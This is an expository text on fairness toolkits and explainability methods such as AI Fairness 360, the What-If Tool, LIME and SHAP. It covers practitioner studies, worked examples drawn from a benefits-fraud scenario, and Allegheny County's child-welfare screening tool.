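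These perfect scores describe the weighted records. A model trained on them can still favour one group, so the user has to test its predictions as well. Bellamy and colleagues ran such tests on three public datasets, covering income, credit and reoffending, with 25 random splits of each. Reweighing improved fairness considerably with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also improved fairness but reduced accuracy significantly. Results varied most on the credit data, which has only 1,000 records. Overall, the tests are reasonable evidence that reweighing does what its inventors intended.

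However, the calculation assumes that every label is correct. Suppose that eight of the 28 people in group B labeled "fraudulent" had only made honest mistakes on the form. With the right labels, 20 of the 40 people in group B would be honest, a rate of 0.5, and disparate impact would be 0.83 without any weights. If nobody finds the errors, reweighing still brings disparate impact to 1. The eight people stay in the training data as frauds, each with a weight of about 0.74, and the model learns to label similar people as fraudulent. The accuracy figures don't reveal the problem either, because they measure agreement with the same labels.

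The method that edits labels before training does so to meet a statistical target, and nobody reopens the files to find out which people were honest.

Very different policies can also produce equal rates. Reweighing lowered group A's favourable rate from 0.6 to 0.48, and someone could reasonably object to that. If the office had labelled all 100 people fraudulent, the statistical parity difference would have been 0 from the start. The metrics also cover only groups that have a column in the table. A model might wrongly flag people who struggle with forms, but nobody would see this in the metrics unless the office had recorded who they were.

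The formula doesn't address whether the office should score claimants at all. A public body can reweigh its data, as Amsterdam did for a model that screened welfare applications, and still have to settle that question. Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't capture the full scope of fairness. They relate the metrics to *distributive justice*, which concerns who receives which benefits, and suggest that later versions of the toolkit could address compensation for people harmed by a decision.

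### Probing a model with the What-If Tool

The What-If Tool needs a trained model and a set of example cases. It plots each case as a dot, and the user can click on one, change a value and run the model again. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *The What-If Tool* with a neural network that predicts from American census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The network gave one person a score of 0.336, predicting an income below $50,000. When they raised the person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991.

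The user can also find the most similar person for whom the model predicted a different outcome, a person Wexler and colleagues call a counterfactual example. In the census case, the nearest one was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had capital gains of $0. This was strange, since raising the gains had also turned the prediction positive. A chart of the score across the full range of capital gains explained the result. The network had learned that small gains indicated a lower income and large gains a higher one, while zero gains, which about 90 percent of the people in the data had, indicated neither in particular.

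The What-If Tool defines the "most similar" person as the one with the smallest total distance across all features. For a numerical feature such as age, the distance is the difference between two people's values divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. A five-year difference counts as 0.5 if the standard deviation is ten years. For a category such as occupation, the distance is 0 if two people have the same value. If their values differ, it is the probability that any two people in the dataset would share a value.

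The What-If Tool lets the user choose between two ways of adding up the differences between people's features, but the standard measure treats every feature as equally relevant. A refused loan applicant may dispute that. She might think that her rent record makes her similar to people who got loans, and that her marital status should not count. Changing only her recorded sex has a related weakness, because it leaves her occupation and working hours the same, although both may reflect how employers treat women.

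For whole groups, the user sets a *cost ratio*, which is how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. The tool then finds the threshold that minimises the total cost on the loaded data. The default ratio is 1, so a false alarm counts the same as a miss and the best threshold is the most accurate one. The ratio expresses a moral judgement as a number. At a benefits office, the user would have to decide how many undetected frauds are as bad as one honest family waiting for its money, and the software does not determine who is entitled to make that decision.

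The user can also apply a fairness strategy, which gives each group its own threshold. *Demographic parity* makes the share of positive predictions similar across groups, and in the census example it raised the threshold for men and lowered it for women. *Equal accuracy* makes the share of correct predictions similar. A third option, *equal opportunity*, is defined differently for the two tools. Wexler and colleagues define it by the share of people with positive predictions who really are positive, while Bellamy and colleagues define it by the share of truly positive people who receive a positive prediction. A developer who used both tools and relied on these written definitions could mistake two different tests for the same one.

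Wexler and colleagues initially hoped that data journalists, activists and civil society groups would use the tool. After testing it with a variety of people, they narrowed the audience to those with some machine learning experience, such as students, data scientists and product managers, because a user needs a trained model and a dataset. A campaign group investigating a benefits model would normally have neither, so although the software is free, the group would still need whoever holds the model to give it access.

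The What-If Tool can be very useful to people who have access to the model. One researcher at a large technology company noticed that changing a certain feature never affected the predictions, although it should have mattered a lot. A bug had kept the feature out of the live model for some time. An engineer comparing two medical models found that the code for one had swapped a patient's first and last measurements. Both people looked past individual outputs to find faults in the data and code, and both could get those faults repaired. But they were checking whether the system worked as intended, and each worked for the company whose system they were testing.

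### How practitioners used the toolkits

Several studies published from 2019 to 2023 examined what people in industry need from fairness toolkits and how they use them. The first, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), found that toolkit designers had concentrated on a part of the pipeline that mattered less to many teams. It drew on interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten large companies and a survey of 267 people. Research on fairness mostly treated the training data as fixed and corrected the model, but most interviewees saw data collection as the most important place to intervene. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73 percent had collected more data.

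An engineer who worked on automated essay scoring explained that the model needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students to score them fairly, but the team's data contained very few. Reweighing could have made those few essays count for more, but it couldn't have added new ones.

Many teams couldn't complete the first step in AI Fairness 360 because they had no column for the protected attribute. American schools, for instance, often aren't allowed to share individual pupils' details. One team that worked on automated hiring built a model to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided against using it. Other teams didn't know which groups to look for. One interviewee said that a team learns about its fairness problems "if someone raises hell online". Another pointed out that for a program that assesses writing, the relevant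 division might be between native and non-native speakers.

That last remark describes a poor kind of accountability. The people who were harmed raised the question, and the company had to respond to the publicity, but only after the system was in use and only if enough people complained. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had already attracted bad press, so their interviewees may have been unusually keen to improve. Even so, only 21 percent of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36 percent said it gave fairness none.

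In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) recruited practitioners who had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit, and asked them to build a model to help teachers in Portuguese secondary schools decide which pupils needed extra tutoring. The participants then explored AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, a similar toolkit that Microsoft started, and tried one of them on their model while thinking aloud. Eleven people completed the study. A separate survey collected usable answers from 56 people, 21 of whom finished it.

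Some participants changed the problem to suit the software. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade, but five of them switched to sorting people into categories because both toolkits supported that better. A teacher with ten hours of tutoring to give could use predicted grades to rank the pupils, but sorting them into those who do and don't need help wouldn't show who is struggling most. Only two participants objected to letting a toolkit determine the form of the problem.

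Nine of the eleven participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered whether other columns could act as proxies for the deleted one. During the coding stage, most participants copied examples from the documentation, and only one thought through what a particular metric or sensitive feature would mean for these pupils.

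An hour-long session encourages shortcuts, and eleven newcomers are a small group. But participants said they were short of time at work too, and 14 of the 24 survey respondents who answered the question said they would look for the fastest solution. Deng and colleagues also admit that their task left little room to question whether machine learning was appropriate, because the researchers had already decided that it was. They propose that future toolkits prompt developers to ask whether they should build a model at all.

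In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tried to determine whether toolkits narrow people's thinking or whether people who think narrowly use toolkits in a narrow way. They interviewed 30 practitioners as they worked on medical data. Twenty already knew Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten, who had no practical experience with fairness methods, first planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. After a tutorial on one of the toolkits, they worked on a similar problem, predicting how heavily people would use medical services.

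Before the tutorial, the ten beginners didn't naturally think about whether their model was fair. Afterwards they discussed gaps between groups, compared metrics and looked for ways to reduce the gaps. So the toolkits did prompt them to consider fairness when they otherwise wouldn't have, at least in the interview. But twelve of the 30 participants used the toolkits uncritically, either running every metric without considering what it meant or declaring the model satisfactory when an arbitrary metric reached a certain value. Six of the ten beginners did this, as did four of the nine with more experience and two of the eleven with the most.

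Based on this evidence, Balayn and colleagues call toolkits double-edged, and one of their participants described fairness at many companies as "just a small checkbox". Their results are more favourable to toolkits than that quote suggests. They found no evidence that toolkits made anyone more or less likely to consider wider harms, such as whether the system should exist. Uncritical use was also rarer among experienced people, which is some evidence against the idea that toolkits gradually weaken their users' judgement. But the groups are too small to rule it out, and uncritical users may leave the field before gaining much experience.

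Conversation seems to have influenced participants more than the toolkit did. All ten participants who had regularly discussed fairness with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines judged their choices by the specific case. One beginner said the interviewer's questions did more than the toolkit to change his or her mind. This also complicates the comparison before and after the tutorial, because most people would think about harm if a researcher repeatedly asked them about it during a two-hour session.

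Participants who did notice a serious problem could not always do anything about it. They told Balayn and colleagues that they could try to make harms visible, but the people who had requested the model had the final say on its use. Very few worked in organisations that had clearly assigned responsibility for harms. The software gives these developers evidence to show to a manager, and some valued it for that reason, but it does not oblige the manager to explain why the company went ahead anyway.

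### The gaps in 2025

These four years of research concern early versions of a few programs, and developers have since produced many more. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 226 tools for responsible AI, including questionnaires and guides as well as software. It sorts them by who they are for and which stage of the pipeline they address. Most of the tools help designers and developers with data, modelling and testing. Comparatively few are for an organisation's leaders, the people who use a system or the communities it affects.

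Tools are also scarce for two early stages: investigating whether adding AI to a decision would improve on current practice, and translating the organisation's needs into a technical problem. A benefits office is in the first stage when it considers whether to score claimants, and in the second when it defines fraud as something a model could predict.

Only 36.3 percent of the 226 tools came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, even though a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. Kuehnert and colleagues argue that unchecked tools may give a false sense of assurance. Their count doesn't cover the whole field, because they left out tools meant for governments and policymakers, as well as many narrow technical methods. It therefore doesn't show how well equipped a regulator or a parliament is to question a system from outside. Within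 organisations, it suggests that the growing number of tools has done little to change who uses them or when.

### Lay people and loan decisions

Interactive designs address part of this criticism. Researchers can let people without technical training judge individual decisions and retrain the model on their judgements, instead of leaving the developer to choose a metric. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) tried this twice with a model that accepts or rejects loan applications, using public data from the lender Home Credit.

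In the first study, 58 people with no background in AI spent 20 minutes looking through 1,000 applications. They could mark a decision as fair or unfair and change how much weight the model should give each of 49 features. They couldn't see what their feedback did. Afterwards, the researchers added the judged cases to the training data and reversed any decision a participant had called unfair, so that a rejected applicant became an example of someone the model should accept.

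The pooled feedback moved the model slightly towards equal treatment of groups. Taka and colleagues measured this with the demographic parity ratio, a form of disparate impact that divides the lowest group's acceptance rate by the highest group's. When they used only the cases marked unfair, the ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.77 for gender, from 0.65 to 0.68 for marital status, and from 0.46 to 0.47 for age, while accuracy fell from 66.6 to 65.0 percent. These are small changes for 58 people's work, and a method from AI Fairness 360 might well have achieved more. But many participants evidently had other concerns. The feature whose weight most of them changed was car ownership, and on average they wanted it to count for much less. A developer who checked only gender, age and marital status would have missed that objection.

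In the second study, 66 people could mark decisions as unfair and adjust the weights, and this time the model retrained at once. They saw its new decisions, its accuracy and two fairness metrics for each protected attribute, and could undo their last change. Their pooled feedback did not make the model consistently fairer. When the researchers combined everyone's unfair marks, the ratio improved from 0.71 to 0.75 for marital status, but fell from 0.85 to 0.83 for gender and from 0.68 to 0.63 for age. When they also included the new weights, all three ratios fell, with age dropping to 0.53.

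The participants' ideas of fairness help explain this. Before they started, 31 of the 66 chose the view that people should be treated the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group. Taka and colleagues relate this view to *counterfactual fairness*, which in their version tests whether a decision would change if, for example, the applicant's gender were different. Only 25 chose the view that protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged, which is closer to the two metrics on the screen. So nearly half the participants worked towards an idea of fairness that the display did not measure. The pooled model's counterfactual fairness, which participants never saw, barely changed.

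This design lets more people question the model and gives them access to more of it than the toolkits do. People with no training in AI changed the model's training examples and the importance of its features, whereas a developer using AI Fairness 360 would normally adjust weights and thresholds. They could also object to features that no law protects.

Participants still had to object in the form the researchers gave them. When they marked a decision unfair, the training data treated the opposite decision as correct. A participant who agreed with a rejection but thought the lender should not have used the applicant's marital status could express part of that objection by moving a slider. Someone who thought nobody should grant loans by this method had no way to say so. Seventeen participants in the second study complained of too much information or too little time.

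No one's loan depended on the outcome, and the participants were paid volunteers from a recruitment website, with no standing to demand an explanation from a lender that ignored them. In a real system, someone would also have to decide whose feedback to use. Taka and colleagues noticed that feedback from some participants in the first study hadn't improved any metric for any protected attribute, but left open how to identify such people and what to do with their feedback. If a lender discarded it for that reason, it would be using the metrics to decide which of the public's views on fairness counted, although one purpose of asking the public was to find out which metrics to use.

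## Explainability tools: LIME and SHAP

Fairness toolkits mostly compare groups, but someone who has been refused a payment usually wants to know about that one decision. LIME, which the 2021 critique also named, and SHAP, a related method published in 2017, produce post-hoc explanations. They run separately from the model, after it has produced an output, and usually list the inputs that influenced that output most. Both can work on models whose calculations are too complicated for anyone to follow.

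### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A complicated model may behave simply near a single case, as a curve looks straight from close up. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's predictions near that case and presents the simple model's weights as the explanation.

Suppose that a benefits office's model gives a claimant a risk score of 60 out of 100. She has recently changed her bank account and moved house. LIME would proceed as follows:

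1. It describes the case in terms a person can understand, here two yes-or-no features, "changed account" and "moved house". For a text the features might be words, and for a photograph, patches of the image.
2. It perturbs the case, which means making many copies with some of the features removed at random.
3. It runs the original model on each copy and records the score.
4. It weights each copy by how close it is to the real case.
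5. It fits a simple model to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few features, so that errors on close copies matter most.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as an optimisation problem:

ξ(*x*) = the *g* in *G* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)

Here *x* is the case, *f* is the original model and *g* is a candidate from a family *G* of simple models. The term *L* measures how badly *g* matches *f* near *x*, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. In their experiments the penalty is just a limit on the number of features. *L* adds up the squared errors over all the copies:

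*L* = Σ πₓ(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Each *z* is a copy, and *z*′ is its yes-or-no description. The copy's closeness weight, πₓ(*z*), is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the real case and σ is a width the user sets. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78, and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02.

With two features there are only four possible versions of the claimant. Suppose that the weight halves for each feature removed:

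| Version of the claimant | Model's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Changed account and moved house (the real case) | 60 | 1 |
| Changed account only | 30 | 0.5 |
| Moved house only | 20 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 10 | 0.25 |

The best-fitting sum gives about 33 points to the change of account and 23 to the move, on top of a starting value of 1. The total is about 58, slightly short of 60, because a simple sum can't represent the 20 extra points the model adds when both features occur together. If the weight instead fell to a tenth for each feature removed, the change of account would get 38 points and the move 28. The two calculations use the same model and claimant and differ only in a LIME setting.

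Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no simple sum that fits a model that is very irregular even near the case being explained. They suggest estimating how well the sum fits and showing the user that estimate. In their tests, LIME found over 90 percent of the features that mattered. They ran these tests on models that used at most ten features for any case, so that they knew which ones mattered.

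Ribeiro et al. also tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Then they showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the same students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. There was no control group, and being asked the same questions twice may have made some students more suspicious. But it's hard to see why 13 more students would have mentioned snow without the explanations.

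### How SHAP divides a score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on Shapley values from game theory. Shapley values divide a joint payment among players when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's score is the payment.

The claimant's score is 10 with neither feature, 30 with the change of account (A), 20 with the move (B) and 60 with both. The calculation adds the features one at a time, in every possible order:

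| Order | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

Splitting the 20 extra points equally gives 30 to A and 20 to B. Together with the starting value of 10, these add up to 60.

The general formula for feature *i*, out of *n* features, is:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

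The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v* gives the score when only the features in a given set are known. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, the fraction is always ½, so φ for A is ½ × 20 + ½ × 40 = 30.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up a value for each feature, only Shapley values have three properties:

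- *Local accuracy*: the values and the starting value add up to the model's actual output.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent gets nothing.
- *Consistency*: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its value doesn't fall.

LIME's usual weights don't guarantee this, which is why its total for the claimant was 58 rather than 60. Lundberg and Lee found different weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values.

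Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP keeps the known features fixed and averages the score over other people's values for the rest. The starting value of 10 is the average score when nothing is known about the claimant. With 20 features there are more than a million possible sets of known features, so the software usually estimates the result, and often assumes the features are unrelated. But people who move house may well be more likely to change banks, in which case some of the combinations the software scores would be rare or impossible in real life.

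### What the numbers leave open

A LIME explanation shows which features a simple approximation of the model relies on near the claimant's case, and how heavily. A SHAP explanation divides the difference between her score and an average score among her features. Both describe the model and do not identify causes in the world. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, give the example of an illness caused by smoking. If the data include patients' ages but not whether they smoke, the explanation may include age as a factor.

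The claimant may also ask whether changing banks is a good reason to suspect her. Someone who has just left a violent partner might change her bank account and address in the same week. SHAP would still assign 30 points to the change of account, even if it was a poor reason for suspicion. In the husky experiment, LIME highlighted the snow, but the students had to judge for themselves that snow was a bad reason to call a dog a wolf.

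If she asks why the office uses this criterion at all, the answer lies in earlier decisions, such as how past claims were labelled and which features were chosen. LIME and SHAP work on the finished model, so they can't recover the reasons for those decisions.

### How data scientists read explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could use such tools to find common faults. Eleven people at a large technology company used either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough that each feature's effect can be plotted directly. Kaur and colleagues had planted faults in the census data behind the models. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age, so that 38-year-olds seemed unusually well paid.

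Four of the eleven participants noticed the problem with age. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six issues, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted SHAP partly because it was popular and publicly available.

In a survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues showed the real charts to about half. The rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. This second group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for use as the first group did and was no more likely to voice suspicion. About two thirds of all respondents leaned towards using the model. Only 5.6 percent could accurately say what the scores on a chart for a single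 prediction represented, and more than half did not understand them at all.

Participants could not explore the data themselves, and their answers had no consequences, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. More experienced people read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model. People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP ones. This somewhat supports choosing a simpler model over explaining a complicated one, especially as the two models were about equally accurate on this dataset.

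These results are compatible with the husky experiment, because snow highlighted in a photograph is an obvious fault, while a spike at age 38 is easy to rationalise. More information doesn't necessarily help. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people how a model worked did not change how willing they were to follow its predictions. Too much transparency could even lead people to follow a mistaken prediction, because it overloaded them with information.

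### When explanations disagree

Many data scientists check one explanation against another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen two explanations of a refused loan that differed on whether a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

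Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. Their simplest measure, *feature agreement*, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. If two lists of five share four features, the agreement is 0.8. A stricter measure, *rank agreement*, counts only features that have the same rank in both lists.

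On a dataset about criminal defendants, feature agreement was among the higher scores. But the dataset has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and the score can't fall below 0.6. Disagreement was much clearer for a model that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both used the same large patches of the image. Their rank correlation was about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. How much the methods disagree therefore depends heavily on the data and on how each method divides it up.

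Two explanations can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. In the benefits example, the claimant's change of account received 30, 33 or 38 points, and each figure is a correct answer to a slightly different question. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that users should not overlook LIME's own uncertainty.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. Some chose a method for its theory or because its paper was more recent, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had faced such conflicts at work, seven had a personal rule of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two used a measure such as fidelity to the model. The paper's prominent figure of 86 percent refers to the 12 people in the first two groups, so it comes from a very small sample. Still,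 even a few people choosing by intuition is a bad sign, because an explanation is most useful when the model does something nobody expected. A person who assumed that the classifier looked at the animals' ears could have dismissed the explanation that highlighted the snow.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often, with an adjustable level of disagreement. This would save developers from choosing between conflicting lists of features, but it wouldn't make those features better reasons for a model's decision.

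### When the explainer has something to lose

A developer who gets two conflicting explanations can run more tests, but a refused applicant normally sees only one, chosen by the organisation that refused her. Bordt and colleagues therefore distinguish cooperative situations, such as debugging, where everyone wants the model to work well, from adversarial ones, where the parties' interests conflict. A bank that expects an applicant to challenge its decision has little incentive to give her an explanation that would help her.

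The bank needn't lie, because it can choose among many plausible explanations:

- It can pick the method and its settings. On a public credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant. These take the form "you would have got the loan if your income had been €10,000 higher".
- It can pick the model. On a medical dataset, two models made the same prediction for 94 percent of patients, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for patients about whom they agreed.
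- It can pick the *reference dataset*, the people with whom SHAP compares the applicant. If a bank compares a woman only with other women, her sex is the same as everyone else's and SHAP gives it a value of zero, even if the model marks women down. If the bank compares her with all applicants, her sex can receive a large share of the score.

An outsider would find it hard to object to any of these choices, because no explanation is uniquely correct. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner, such as a regulator, has little use for the explanations. The examiner must be able to run cases through the model to check that the explanations relate to it at all, and with that access can test the model for discrimination directly. They conclude that in adversarial situations explanations of single decisions are "either trivial or harmful".

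This is convincing for a regulator, but too sweeping for an individual. The claimant can't run tests on the model, but if her explanation lists "moved house" and she has lived at the same address for ten years, she has found an error in her file. A copy of her data would also reveal it, though she could easily miss one wrong entry among a hundred. The two sides' interests may also overlap, since a benefits office wants to pay honest people, although it also wants to win appeals. The experiments also don't measure how many organisations choose a flattering explanation, only how free they are to do so.

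Bordt and colleagues expected that models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation would leave less room for manipulation, though they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial situations. Amsterdam later chose an explainable model to screen welfare applications.

### Starting from the questions people ask

Another response is to find out what people want to know and then choose a method. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a bank of questions that users ask about AI systems. They began with nine types of question, based on earlier research and on what existing methods could answer, and discussed them with 20 designers and related staff at IBM. The examples below apply these types to a benefits office.

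| Type | Example | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Which past claims did the model learn from? | A description of the training data |
| Output | What does a score of 60 mean? | A description of the output |
| Performance | How often does it flag honest people? | Test results |
| How | How does it score people in general? | The most important features overall, or a set of rules |
| Why | Why did this claimant score 60? | LIME, SHAP or similar past cases |
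| Why not | Why didn't it clear her request? | A similar case with a different result |
| What if | What if she hadn't moved house? | Running the model again with that change |
| How to be that | What is the smallest change that would have cleared her? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering the result? | A rule that covers her case |

LIME and SHAP mainly address the "why" questions. In the interviews, Liao and colleagues collected 170 questions that users had asked or might ask, and 124 of them fitted the nine types. They set aside 22 of the others as too specific to one product and used the remaining 24 to add five more forms of question to the bank.

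The designers said users mostly wanted explanations so they could act on them. A supply manager who learns a delivery will be late needs to know whether the cause is a storm or something a phone call could fix. A designer of a clinical tool said doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it".

Liao, Pribić and colleagues later turned the idea into a design process in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), and demonstrated it on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. In this process, a team uses the users' questions to choose explanation methods, design the interface and evaluate the result.

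This approach shows people more of the pipeline than a list of features does. An answer to an input question might show that most of the past claims came from one city, and a performance figure might give a claimant grounds to challenge the threshold. But the questions came from designers reporting on behalf of users, and all the designers worked for one company. The nine starting types also reflect what the methods can answer, and none covers whether a criterion is justified. Some designers added that explanations had to be balanced against the company's other interests, such as protecting proprietary data and avoiding legal trouble. Bordt and colleagues describe this conflict, and a better list of questions can't resolve it.

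### Evidence without a recommendation

Most explainable systems recommend an answer and then justify it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller instead proposes "evaluative AI", in which the system need not recommend anything. It may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The decision maker picks a hypothesis to examine, and the system supplies evidence for and against it. The decision maker can also compare two hypotheses and decides which to explore next.

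One way to calculate such evidence is the *weight of evidence*, the logarithm of a ratio:

weight = log [P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

Suppose that 30 percent of fraudulent claimants had recently changed their bank account, compared with 10 percent of honest ones. The ratio is 3, so a recent change of account is evidence for fraud, with a weight of about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). If 20 percent of fraudulent claimants and 60 percent of honest ones had an earlier claim without problems, that history has a weight of about −1.1. If the two facts are unrelated within each group, their weights cancel out for a claimant who has both.

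The person also needs to know how common fraud is. If 2 percent of claimants are fraudulent, the change of account raises the probability only to about 6 percent. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) studied ten machine learning practitioners. Most used a weight-of-evidence tool successfully but struggled with background concepts such as starting probabilities. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applied the method to images of skin lesions so users can see evidence for and against several diagnoses.

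*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports a controlled comparison of three designs, which gave participants a recommendation, only an explanation, or evidence for each hypothesis. People who received evidence made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation, and were less likely to over-rely on the system by following it when it was wrong. They were slightly more likely to under-rely on it by rejecting its help when it was right, but much less likely to do so than people who received only an explanation.

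*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that a comparison of these designs found that weighing hypotheses did not take people longer, though it counted only three studies that directly applied Miller's framework. But *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that weighing hypotheses takes more mental effort, and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. A benefits agent with dozens of cases a day might well prefer one too, so the results are encouraging but don't establish how the design would work in an office.

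The DWP guards against automation bias by hiding the risk score from its agents. Evaluative AI would also withhold a verdict, but it would give agents hypotheses to examine. An agent could consider whether a claimant had made an honest mistake, provided that the office had recorded honest mistakes separately from fraud. But participants in *From Evidence to Decision* relied more on the evidence they were shown and less on their own background knowledge, which might be an agent's best protection against faulty labels.

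### Explanations and the power to object

An explanation from LIME or SHAP supplies only the information component of accountability as Bovens defines it. The value of that information depends on what the recipient can do with it.

If the claimant learns that her change of account added 30 points and she never changed it, she can ask the office to correct the record. If she did change it, she could wait longer before changing banks next time. Bordt and colleagues call this *recourse*. It may get her next request through, but it means adapting to the criterion instead of challenging it. To challenge it, she needs someone to be required to show that changes of account predict fraud well enough to justify delaying payments to honest people. European law gives some people a right to information about automated decisions, but Bordt and colleagues cite the legal scholar Hildebrandt, who argues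 that data protection law requires a justification of the decision, not just an account of how the model reached it.

An explanation can leave a claimant worse off if she cannot demand such a justification. Bordt and colleagues fear that a precise list of factors will make a decision look objective when it isn't. The claimant might then give up an appeal that she could have won. They infer this from the ambiguity of the methods, and did not test it on people who had been refused.

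The same list is more useful to a tribunal that can order the office to produce its figures. It could also help claimants as a group. Each claimant can see only her own 30 points, but a welfare charity that collected a hundred explanations might notice how often changes of account appeared, and could ask MPs to raise the matter with the department.

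## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have often corrected a risk score that they see without any explanation. They decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect lead to an investigation in the county, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores each report. Researchers have compared thousands of these scores with what staff did, so the county's experience is a hard test of the 2021 claim that human agency has no effect in the loop.

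### What the tool predicts and who sees the score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate certain reports, including those of physical or sexual abuse. Staff can choose whether to investigate the others, such as those of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The tool affects only these discretionary reports. They made up about 82 percent of the total after its introduction, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

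The model estimates the probability of danger so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). It does not predict abuse directly. The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. That version used records of child welfare involvement, crime, public behavioural health services and public assistance, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022).

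The screening tool originally used two models. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and the other predicted whether the child would be reported again within two years if it didn't. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest score across all the children and both models. If one child scored 1 and 15 and a sibling scored 10 and 3, staff saw 15. The county later dropped the second model because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. It also stopped using public assistance records in the tool.

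A caseworker took the call, gathered information, judged the child's risk and safety, and recommended whether to investigate. The caseworker ran the tool only after making this recommendation. A supervisor reviewed the report and the score and made the final decision. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. A supervisor could override the label by documenting the reasons. Cheng and colleagues calculate that supervisors did so for 21 percent of the children with this label.

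The county has since changed the screen. A score of 18 to 20 now produces a "high-risk protocol" label if at least one child is under 16, and a score of 1 to 12 produces a "low-risk protocol" label if every child is at least seven. Staff see the label instead of the score, and the software preselects the matching decision. Supervisors can change that decision, and regularly do. In Baum and Laux's terms, this moves the supervisor some way from a gate towards a switch, because the preselected decision stands unless someone objects. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so it can't influence the later decision to open a case or seek a child's removal.

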